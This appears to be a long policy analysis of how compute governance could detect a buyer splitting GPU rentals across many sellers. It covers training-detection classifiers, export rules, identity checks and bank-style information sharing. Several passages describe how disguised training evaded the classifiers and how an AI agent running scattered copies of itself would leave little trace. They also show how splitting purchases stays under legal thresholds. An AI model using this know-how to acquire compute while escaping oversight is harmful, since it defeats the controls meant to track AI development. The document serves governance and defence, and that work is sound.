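Newer tests have done better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They read these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

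That false-alarm rate would still be a problem for a large cloud. If a million customers were doing something other than training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 30,600 of them. More than 60% of the runs in the experiment were training, so most of the classifier's alarms were correct. A smaller share would be correct at a cloud where training was rare. A seller can set the classifier to flag only clearer cases, but it would then miss more training runs.

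Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training jobs, retrained the classifier on the disguises and then invented new ones. When they used their knowledge of how the classifier worked to design a type of disguise it had not yet been trained on, it caught only 43–87% of the jobs. But it caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several GPUs together. This is encouraging for detecting training on 8-GPU servers, though the runs averaged only about five GPU-minutes each and a real customer would have months to experiment.

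The results also assume that customers can't tamper with the measurements. This is plausible when the seller controls the host machine's operating system, but much less plausible when the customer rents a bare machine and installs its own system, unless the seller can take the measurements another way.

Using an external sensor removes the need to trust the machine's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training stood out because the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which causes a distinctive change in power.

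Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of training under three disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule for spotting the weight update. The biggest limitation is that all the recordings came from a single chip. Somebody would also have to attach a probe to every GPU, which would be difficult across 64 sellers and close to impossible for gaming PCs in people's homes.

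*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting training from a whole data center's power use. The chips in an ordinary training run all pause to exchange data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of recordings still revealed at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

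This method probably wouldn't detect a small piece of a divided training run. In the simulations, the main job accounts for 90% of the power available to AI work. Eight GPUs in a data center with 10,000 account for less than 0.1%, and other customers' jobs would hide their rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also haven't tested the method on measurements from a real data center.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measuring how long a GPU takes to calculate and to access memory. These timings could show that the chip is in use even if its owner has tampered with its software. The method seems more useful for finding undeclared use than for identifying a seller's paying customers.

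All of these methods could get worse as training and running a model become more alike, a possibility that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises. Even a perfect classifier would solve only part of the problem, because most training is legitimate and knowing that an 8-GPU server is training a model doesn't reveal who else is working on the same model. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's method needs reliable classification at every cloud, but it needs reliable identities just as much.

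### Traffic between sites

The data that jobs send each other could reveal that they are parts of the same workload, even when the accounts have nothing in common. When a divided training run exchanges updates, one seller's equipment records data leaving for an internet address, and another seller's equipment records a similar amount arriving at almost the same time. Some sellers already have records of traffic because they charge for it. Kryś and colleagues suggest watching the amount of data and the addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

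Seferis and Fist are optimistic about this signal. They say a normal training job should exchange no data with the outside world, so any job that looks like training and does exchange data is suspicious. They also expect updates to be large and sent at regular intervals. But when they wrote, low-communication training had worked only for small models, and they thought it was unclear whether it would scale.

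Covenant-72B has since shown that training across sites works for a model with 72 billion parameters, and the size of its updates makes Seferis and Fist's data threshold, D, look too high. They propose multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each update is 140 gigabytes. A 100-day run with one update every 10 seconds would have 864,000 updates, totaling about 121 million gigabytes. Dividing by 1,000 gives a threshold of 121,000 gigabytes. But with exchanges every 500 steps and compression like Covenant-72B's, each site would send only about 3,300 gigabytes in 100 days.

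The sellers could lower D, but 3,300 gigabytes over 100 days averages 3 megabits a second, about as much as one video stream. Many unrelated companies' servers exchange that much data for backups or ordinary business. The timing of the transfers may not help much either. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could make the intervals less regular.

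Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled large training runs on small, scattered clusters and concluded that monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective, because the runs could work at ordinary household connection speeds. Rahman expects whistleblowers, conventional investigations and registers of chip ownership to be more effective. The analysis extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many, so it is better evidence about traffic than about the quality of the finished models.

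*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more thorough form of monitoring. A device on a data center's internet connection would record a timestamped hash of everything that goes in or out. If an inspector asked, the operator would have to show that the jobs it had declared could account for the traffic. This might work for a few large data centers under an international agreement, but it would be a heavy burden for a small company that rents out a dozen servers.

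### Buyers who only run copies

An agent that runs separate copies of itself leaves the least evidence for these methods to detect, because the copies may never contact each other. A classifier would correctly classify every server as not training a model, so Seferis and Fist's method would ignore them all.

*Beyond Training* (2026) also finds that scattered work of this kind leaves different signals from scattered training. In its hardest case, someone runs an open model on a personal computer, where no company or network can monitor it. *Beyond Training* suggests that governments would have to control the chips themselves in such cases.

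Rented GPUs are easier to monitor because the seller has to bill someone for them. Sellers can add up those bills without classifying the jobs or measuring traffic, so counting GPUs per customer would work for running copies of a model as well as for training. But it would also flag honest companies that were growing, so the sellers would have to ask each flagged customer what the GPUs were for and check the answer against other information, such as its revenue or number of users.

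## Rules that count compute across sellers

Sellers' GPU counts can reveal a buyer who splits purchases only if someone collects the counts and adds them up. Few existing rules assign anyone to do this. Most count something else, such as the operations in a training run or the chips at a facility, and those totals may or may not reveal such a buyer.

| Rule | What it counts | Who adds it up | Does a divided purchase still count? |
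|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule (in force since November 19, 2026) | Chip capacity that a foreign data center provides to companies tied to listed countries | The data center and its chip suppliers | Yes across linked sites, probably not across unrelated sellers |
| Small-order exception in the US AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | Exporters, for each recipient | Yes, across shipments |
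| US proposal on cloud customers' identities (2024, apparently never made final) | Foreign customers, and large training runs they carry out | Each cloud, for its own customers and resellers | Each piece gets an identity check, but nobody adds the pieces up |
| EU and California training thresholds | Operations used to train a model | The developer | Yes, wherever the chips are |
| Nvidia's reported conditions | The share of a cloud partner's business that comes from Chinese companies | The partner, and perhaps Nvidia | Only if Nvidia compares its partners' customers |

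### The US rule on remote access

The newest rule comes closest to counting rented compute across sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced it on November 16 in its *News and Updates* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies in China and some other countries from using data centers elsewhere to reach chips they can't freely import. It took effect on November 19, before BIS had considered public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027, according to a summary in National Law Review (2026).

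The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies tied to listed countries. A company is tied to a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A blog post in National Law Review (2026) gives the list as Macau plus 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

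Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. By the blog post's calculation, a data center would cross the threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 servers with 8 each. With Nvidia's newer B200, it would take only 334.

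TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips customers can use at once, regardless of how long they rent them. If the buyer in the opening example were a Chinese company renting abroad, its 512 H100s would total about 8.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold even at a single seller. If it rented 512 B200s instead, the total would be 18.4 million, which is over the threshold, but if it split them evenly across 64 sellers, each would provide only 288,000, or 2.4% of the threshold.

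The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted compute differently. It let exporters send small amounts of computing power to most countries without a license, up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the number of shipments didn't matter as long as the total stayed under the limit. Seventeen shipments of 100 H100s would have just exceeded it. A rule against structuring should work this way, but this one applied to chips a company received, not chips it rented. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally withdraws it.

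The new rule also leaves out much of this subject. It doesn't cover AI agents as such. An agent working for a French company could rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia without coming near the threshold, because none of that capacity would go to a company from a listed country. The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the US either, because installing a chip there isn't an export. It also exempts computing power used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users.

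### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier of chips or servers must get information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anybody in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. National Law Review's blog post quotes BIS as saying that this should stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

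Suppose a Chinese company sets up 95 subsidiaries in Singapore, and each rents one server with eight H100s at the same data center. Together they rent 760 H100s, or just over 12 million TPP. An operator that checked only names would take them for 95 small local firms, and would have to trace their ownership to find that they share a parent.

Lawyers disagree, at least in their wording, about how to add up such customers' computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes one total for all the covered companies a data center serves, so ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean a separate total for each customer. WilmerHale's reading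 does more to prevent smurfing, because a buyer would gain nothing by splitting into more companies at one site.

The phrase "to or for" extends the rule to resellers. If a Malaysian data center rents 900 H100s to a Singaporean reseller whose customers are all Chinese, the data center is providing 14.2 million TPP for Chinese companies, even though its only customer is Singaporean. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains or provides AI models for a company from a listed one. The supplier therefore has to know who its customer's customers are, and sometimes who their customers are too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centers the right to demand this information.

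If a data center refuses to answer or can't, that is a "red flag" under the rule. Unless the supplier resolves it before the sale, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask, which GPU sellers otherwise lack, and data centers have a strong reason to answer. BIS (2026) had already used a milder version in January, when it began to consider licenses for exporting H200s to China itself and required the Chinese purchasers to screen their own customers.

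A data center is under the most pressure to comply when it wants to buy more chips, but the duty continues after delivery. If the operator later starts providing too much capacity to covered companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. Under certain conditions, suppliers must also warn recipients about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

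### A test case with three facilities

Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three data centers outside the US. Each rental provides about 4.75 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they provide 14.2 million. The rule adds the rentals together only if the three sites are "linked data centers".

The text, as Legal 500 quotes it, covers data centers that use "networking infrastructure" to connect their facilities "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". BIS adds that digital links count as well as physical ones. The definition describes how the data centers are connected, not whether the customer's jobs are.

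| Who runs the three sites | What the customer runs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One operator that manages them as a single pool | One workload across all three | 14.2 million TPP, over the threshold |
| One operator that manages them as a single pool | Separate jobs at each | Probably also 14.2 million |
| Three unrelated operators | One workload across all three | Unclear, but probably three totals of 4.75 million |
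| Three unrelated operators | Separate jobs at each | Three totals of 4.75 million, under the threshold |

Separate jobs at one operator's linked sites probably count together. The sites stay linked even if the customer doesn't connect its jobs, so the operator is still providing 900 H100s through a linked system.

The hardest case is one workload split across three unrelated sellers. BIS could argue that the customer has linked the sites. In a low-communication training run, for example, the customer's software divides the work among the sites and keeps a copy of the model at each, which looks a lot like sharing resources and replicating data. But three competitors with ordinary internet connections don't operate "as a unified whole" in any normal sense. If using the internet were enough to link them, every data center would be linked to every other. It seems more natural to read the definition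 as covering connections that the data centers themselves have set up or agreed to.

The "and" in the definition could matter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) paraphrases it as "or", which would link sites that do any one of the three things. If sites must do all three to be linked, a customer that only sends different requests to each site would have a good argument that the sites aren't linked, because nothing has to be replicated after the first copy of the model.

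Legal 500 concludes that operators can't evade the rule by splitting capacity across several sites. That seems right for an operator that owns all the sites, but it has little bearing on a customer that spreads its orders among unrelated operators. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) is more careful, stating only that companies can't necessarily judge separate facilities in isolation.

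Even if the law added up a workload split across three unrelated sellers, each seller would see a customer at 40% of the threshold and might not know that the customer was also buying from the other two. A chip supplier that sold to all three could find the same company in all three sets of customer checks, but only if it compared them and the company used recognizable names.

An older rule might still apply to the customer. BIS has required licenses since 2023 for chips exported "for an entity" from a listed country, and it now interprets this to include such a company using more than 50% of a data center's computing power. If each of the three facilities had 500 H100s, the customer would be using 60% of each. If each had 1,000, it would be using 30%, which is below the threshold. This test appears to have no minimum size, so it could affect small sellers whose chips total far less than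 12 million TPP. But a customer could avoid this test too by spreading purchases thinly, for example by using only 8 of a seller's 100 GPUs.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet isn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It repeated this position in 2014. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* traces the 2009 opinion to the definitions in the export-control statute. It adds that BIS also rejected the idea that remote access alone would fall under its limits on services by Americans.

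The new rule tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips. It requires a license to move a chip to a data center for a forbidden use, and export controls have long restricted goods based on how the recipient will use them. This argument is reasonable for chips that haven't left the factory, but weaker for a chip that has been in a Malaysian data center for two years, because the chip doesn't move when the operator finds a new customer. BIS addresses this by calling the change of use a transfer within the country.

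WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule also gives data centers that already serve covered companies 90 days (until about February 17, 2027) to get a license, but it doesn't specify which prohibition the license would lift.

BIS's claim that the 50% test has been part of the law since 2023 may be even more contentious. BIS invites companies that broke the test to report themselves. In a blog post, National Law Review mocks this position as a retroactive ban on rentals that had seemed legal. Many large rentals took place openly in those years, so the industry probably didn't understand the rule as BIS now does.

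The law that BIS wanted is the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't act on it before that Congress ended, and the House passed the bill again in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) names two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

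Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. That would settle most of the argument about authority. The act itself wouldn't require anyone to add up a customer's rentals from different sellers; that would depend on the rules BIS wrote afterward.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

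In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a more general rule that would also have applied to small rentals. It combined two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered the department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report when foreigners trained very powerful models on US clouds, and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

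Under the proposal, a US cloud company would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign. For foreign customers, it would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and identify the beneficial owners. The proposal set no minimum purchase, so a foreign customer renting 8 GPUs would have faced the same basic check as one renting 8,000. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers with enough compute for frontier training.

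The cloud company would also have had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers had a written program for identifying customers, and to give the department a copy on request. If a reseller didn't comply and failed to fix the problem, the cloud company would have had to stop dealing with it within 30 days. This would have helped in the common case where the hardware's owner knows only the reseller's name, though the customer's details would normally have stayed with the reseller.

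If the buyer in the opening example were foreign and all 64 sellers were American, the proposal would have required each seller to record the buyer's name and owner. This would have made the sellers' records much easier to match, but no one would have had a duty to match them. If the buyer were American, the sellers would have had to establish little more than that fact.

Biden's order also gave a temporary definition of the training runs that cloud companies should report. The run had to use more than 10^26 operations on a powerful cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A run divided between two data centers would therefore have fallen outside the definition, whatever its size. The 2024 proposal left the department to set its own technical conditions later. The 2026 rule's term "linked data centers" is at least an improvement, because it allows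 for workloads that span more than one building.

The department hadn't finalized the proposal when Biden left office and doesn't appear to have done so since. Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the main basis for the AI reports. But Trump's own 2021 order stayed in force, so the department could still require identity checks without a new act of Congress.

### Thresholds for training a model

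Some laws set thresholds for the total operations used to train a model and make the developer count them, so no one has to add up sellers' records. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later training, such as reinforcement learning. Neither total depends on where the chips were or how many companies rented them out.

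The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule based on the same quantity, would have required a license to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS has withdrawn that control too.

Thresholds for operations and for chips catch different buyers. A company with 700 H100s would be under the 12 million TPP threshold, but could do 10^25 operations in a little under 14 months. A company that rented 5,000 H100s for a week would be far over the TPP threshold, but would do only about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

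Splitting purchases makes no legal difference to a developer that wants to comply, because its own records contain the full total. If a developer doesn't want to comply, the authorities need another way to find the total, so Seferis and Fist designed a method for comparing cloud companies' records. An agent that runs thousands of copies of a finished model adds nothing to the model's training total, so these laws don't count that growth.

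### Counting by the chip supplier

Nvidia sells chips to many competing clouds, so it could compare customers across them, which no single cloud can do. Its reported 49% limit on cloud partners' sales to Chinese companies may come from BIS's 50% test, but the limit covers all of a partner's Chinese customers together, while the test concerns a company that is the main user.

A percentage limit is a poor way to find a buyer that splits its purchases. A partner with 10,000 GPUs could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, while one with 100 could rent only 49. A Chinese company that rented 8 GPUs from each of 64 partners with 1,000 GPUs each would have 512 GPUs but use only 0.8% of each partner's capacity. The limit could also encourage splitting, because a customer that wants more GPUs than one partner is allowed to rent to it has to go to another.

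Nvidia introduced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, so operators could monitor their chips' condition, power draw and use. If the reports reach Nvidia, it could see that 500 GPUs at ten companies had become busy in the same week, but it couldn't tell from this whether they had one customer or 500. The software could still help check a data center's own account of its business, since an operator that declares 200 rented GPUs shouldn't have 900 running at full capacity.

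The November rule may give suppliers the missing names, because it requires them to collect information about foreign data centers' customer checks. A big supplier could hold information from dozens of competing sellers. But the required evidence about those checks needn't include every customer's name and number of GPUs. Nvidia's chips also often reach data centers through server makers, so the information may be scattered among several suppliers. Cloud companies would have good reason to object if Nvidia used the data to compare their customers, particularly since Nvidia invests in some of their rivals.

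BIS itself will receive monthly reports on certain chip shipments. The rule adds a license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients with a US headquarters or parent. Suppliers that use the exception must report who received the chips, how many and their TPP. BIS can use these reports to add up a recipient's chips across suppliers, but the reports don't cover later rentals of those chips.

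### Who could check identities in a decentralized network

All of these rules need a company that can ask questions and keep records. In a decentralized compute network, the obvious candidates are the developers who wrote the software, the operators of websites used to reach the network, the hosts who own the machines and the firms that handle payments. US courts don't seem to have decided which of them would have to identify someone renting a GPU. In similar cases about financial software, the answer has depended mostly on who keeps control.

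The best-known cases concern Tornado Cash, software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2022. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the department couldn't sanction the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could change, because nobody owned or controlled them. Such a program can't check a user's passport, and its developers can't add a check once they have given up the power to change it.

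That doesn't protect developers who also run a business around the software. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm argued that he never controlled users' money, and asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Two developers of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service, pleaded guilty to a similar charge in 2025 and were sentenced to five and four years in prison. They had run a central server that coordinated the mixing. That August, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime, so prosecutors may be reluctant to charge people who only publish software.

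Spreading control among many people doesn't necessarily remove responsibility. The founders of a trading service called bZx handed control of it to Ooki DAO, a group whose members voted using digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the group, partly for having no program to identify customers. In 2023 a court ordered the group to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Of these cases, this one comes closest to imposing a KYC duty on a decentralized network, but the group never defended itself in court, so its possible defenses went largely untested.

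These precedents apply to compute only by analogy. Money-transmission law covers businesses that accept money from one person and pass it to another. A host that rents out its own GPU is selling a service, and FinCEN's rules generally exempt payments that are only part of selling something other than money transmission. Congress or a regulator would therefore have to create a duty to identify GPU renters.

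Such a duty would be easiest to impose on website operators, because they are often identifiable companies and many already take card payments. But a renter with some technical skill can skip the website and deal with the network directly, as Akash's command-line tools allow. A renter may also be able to avoid payment firms if it already holds cryptocurrency in its own wallet.

Hosts are harder to avoid, since every job has to run on somebody's machine and the host can refuse it. A professional data center could check customers itself, but someone renting out a gaming PC would probably do it badly, and most customers wouldn't want to send a stranger their passport. It would be better for an identity company to check each customer once and issue a digital credential, which hosts would require before accepting a job.

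If a renter used the same credential at every host, anyone with access to the lease records could add up its GPUs, even if it used 64 wallet addresses. On a public ledger, competitors could also see honest companies' purchases. Giving the renter a different credential at each host would protect its privacy, but then nobody could calculate the total unless the identity company kept a list of which credentials belonged to the same renter.

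## How banks share suspicions under Section 314(b)

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, and shields them from lawsuits for doing so. Congress passed the act in October 2001 in response to the September 11 attacks. No compute rule gives competing sellers a similar way to compare their customers.

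### One suspicion at two banks

Suppose a cleaning company with two employees deposits $8,000 in cash at Bank A every Monday, which seems far too much for a business that size. Each deposit is below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Bank A can't see whether the company has accounts elsewhere. Then the company deposits a check drawn on its own account at Bank B, so Bank A knows which bank to ask.

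Both banks must first register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and name at least one contact person. Bank A must take reasonable steps to confirm that Bank B has registered, usually by checking FinCEN's list of participants. Bank A can then ask its question by phone, email or through an electronic platform.

According to FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), Bank A needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the information it shares relates to activity that may involve money laundering or terrorism. It can share the information before deciding that the activity is suspicious, and without identifying any criminal proceeds.

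Bank B does not have to answer. Berkovic, in *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, calls this the program's central design weakness, though Berkovic's company sells software for handling such requests and so benefits from pointing out problems with the manual process.

If Bank B does check, it finds that the company also deposits $8,000 there every Monday. Neither bank has to file a currency report, but together they now know that the company splits $16,000 in cash between them every Monday. This makes structuring a much better explanation than a busy week of cleaning.

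The banks may use what they have learned to identify and report possible laundering or terrorist financing, to decide whether to keep an account or allow a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. They can't use it for marketing or to decide whether to lend to the company. They must also keep it secure, and Berkovic notes that banks' existing procedures for protecting customers' private data are good enough for this.

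Each bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, alone or jointly with the other. They might file nothing if, for example, Bank B knows that the company also owns a car wash that takes mostly cash, which could explain the activity. FinCEN also counts avoiding an unnecessary report as a benefit of sharing.

This case was easy because a check pointed to Bank B. If the company had used 64 banks, Bank A would have had to find the other 63 among thousands of registered institutions. An association of financial institutions can make this easier by letting all its members share information as a group. The 2020 fact sheet allowed a company that isn't a financial institution to set up and run an association, as long as all the members were financial institutions. But somebody still has to become suspicious first, and a person who makes a single $8,000 deposit at each of 64 banks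 gives none of them much reason to ask.

### What the safe harbor covers

The protection from lawsuits is called a safe harbor because it covers only institutions that meet its conditions. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that a bank that meets them isn't liable for sharing the information or for not telling the customer it did so.

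Only institutions that US rules require to have an anti-money-laundering program can take part. These include banks, casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals, but not GPU sellers. Under the regulation, registration is valid for one year, but according to Berkovic the latest fact sheet doesn't mention renewal, so a bank that relied on the fact sheet alone could lose its protection without noticing.

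Sharing across borders is riskier. A US bank may pass information it received under Section 314(b) to a foreign subsidiary for the permitted purposes. But the safe harbor covers this only if the subsidiary is itself subject to the US program requirement, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). Other US and foreign privacy laws still apply.

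Nobody knows how well the safe harbor would hold up in court. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, says in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court has ever tested it and that customers can always sue. The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, because banks don't have to tell customers about the sharing and most of the people who might object never find out.

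### Why the reports themselves stay secret

A bank can't use Section 314(b) to share a suspicious activity report, because US law forbids it from disclosing a report or anything that would reveal whether one exists. Bank A may describe the Monday deposits to Bank B, but may not say whether it has reported them. As an exception, banks filing a joint report can discuss that report freely with each other.

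Secrecy makes sense because a customer who hears about a report can move the money before investigators arrive. Other banks might also treat the report as a finding of guilt, when it is only one bank's untested suspicion.

Every bank sends its suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, which keeps them in one database. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports for the year, and 464 government agencies can search the database. If Banks A and B both report the cleaning company, an investigator can connect the reports even if the banks have never spoken. If neither bank reports it, the company's $8,000 deposits won't appear in the database.

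### When the government asks

Under Section 314(a) of the same act, investigators who reasonably suspect a person or company of terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether they have matching accounts or transactions. The institutions must search their records. According to Berkovic, they have 14 days to do so and can't disclose that FinCEN asked.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 subjects. FinCEN, which sends the requests to 13,887 financial institutions, received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. A few subjects may have had dozens of matches and many none.

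A Section 314(a) search is much better than Section 314(b) at finding all of a suspect's accounts, because thousands of institutions have to look at the same time. But the search starts with a name, so it can't reveal that an unknown person uses 64 banks, and it may miss accounts that a known suspect has opened under other names.

### What changed on June 12, 2026

FinCEN issued a new fact sheet on June 12, 2026 and withdrew the one from 2020. The U.S. Treasury presented the new one as part of the Trump administration's campaign against fraud. America's Credit Unions, a trade group that had asked for several of the changes, quotes the fact sheet most fully in *“Fraud” and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*.

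| Question | 2020 fact sheet | 2026 fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Is suspected fraud covered? | It named fraud among the crimes behind money laundering | Yes, and suspecting fraud is enough |
| Can banks share while something is happening? | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Must the information concern one of the recipient's customers? | Not mentioned | No |
| What data can they share? | Any type, such as video or IP addresses | Any type, with new examples such as device numbers, account closures and alerts from monitoring software |
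| Can they share with foreign institutions? | Not mentioned | Yes, but the safe harbor applies only if the recipient must have a US anti-money-laundering program |
| Can they share a suspicious activity report? | No, except among banks filing it jointly | No, except among banks filing it jointly |

Section 314(b) covers money laundering and terrorism and doesn't mention fraud. FinCEN reasons that money laundering involves the proceeds of certain crimes, and the legal list of those crimes includes mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. A bank that suspects fraud therefore suspects something that may involve laundering. The argument is convincing when a fraud has succeeded, because the thief has to move the money. It is a bit strained when an attempt fails and there are no proceeds, although FinCEN had already allowed banks in 2020 to share information about attempted transactions.

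Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that the fact sheet leaves banks with fewer reasons not to take part. Stipano thinks it is largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position, and doubts that the safe harbor covers fraud itself. FinCEN had already told banks in its 2020 fact sheet that they didn't have to identify any criminal proceeds, which supports Stipano's view that little has changed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* also notes that no law or rule has changed. A later administration could withdraw the guidance, so banks want Congress to put the protection for fraud into the statute.

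The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, confirms in its *Notification* (2026) that a bank can share information about a person even if it has no reason to think the recipient has ever dealt with them. This may be the most important change for finding divided activity. Bank A could send the cleaning company's details, or a device number that several companies have used, to every participant without first knowing that Bank B was involved. The new fact sheet also lists several accounts with the same or similar identifying details, which a careless smurf would leave behind, as a warning sign that banks can share.

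The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) repeats that sharing is voluntary. But banks may feel pressure to take part, because three bank regulators sent out notices about the fact sheet on July 9, and *Beyond AML*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, suggests that examiners may start asking banks about their sharing procedures.

### How many institutions take part

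| Fiscal year | Registered institutions | Institutions citing 314(b) in a report | Suspicious activity reports citing 314(b) | Share of all such reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | 26,400 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 1,690 | 65,480 | 1.4% |

The figures come from FinCEN's annual reviews, including *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) and *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), and several are rounded down. The latest year they cover ended in September 2025, so they can't show whether the new fact sheet has had an effect.

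The number of reports citing Section 314(b) has grown about two and a half times in two years, but fewer than one in 70 reports cite it. Less than a quarter of registered institutions cited it in 2025. Berkovic suggests that a move to a new registration website and lapsed renewals caused some of the 2024 drop in registrations, which would fit with the recovery a year later.

The share of eligible institutions that take part is harder to determine. Berkovic cites an analysis that put it at about 12%, ranging from 2% of money services businesses to over 40% of banks, credit unions and securities brokers. The 7,200 participants equal only 2% of the roughly 335,000 institutions and other filers that send reports to FinCEN, but many of those filers aren't eligible. Small institutions have little time for voluntary work, and those whose questions go unanswered tend to stop asking. Examiners have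 also been more willing to criticize a bank for sharing badly than for not sharing.

Citations of Section 314(b) in banks' reports are only a rough measure of how often banks use it. FinCEN encourages banks to cite it but doesn't require them to, and banks file no report when an exchange clears a customer. If Banks A and B each report the cleaning company after one conversation, though, FinCEN counts two citations.

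### Four systems built differently

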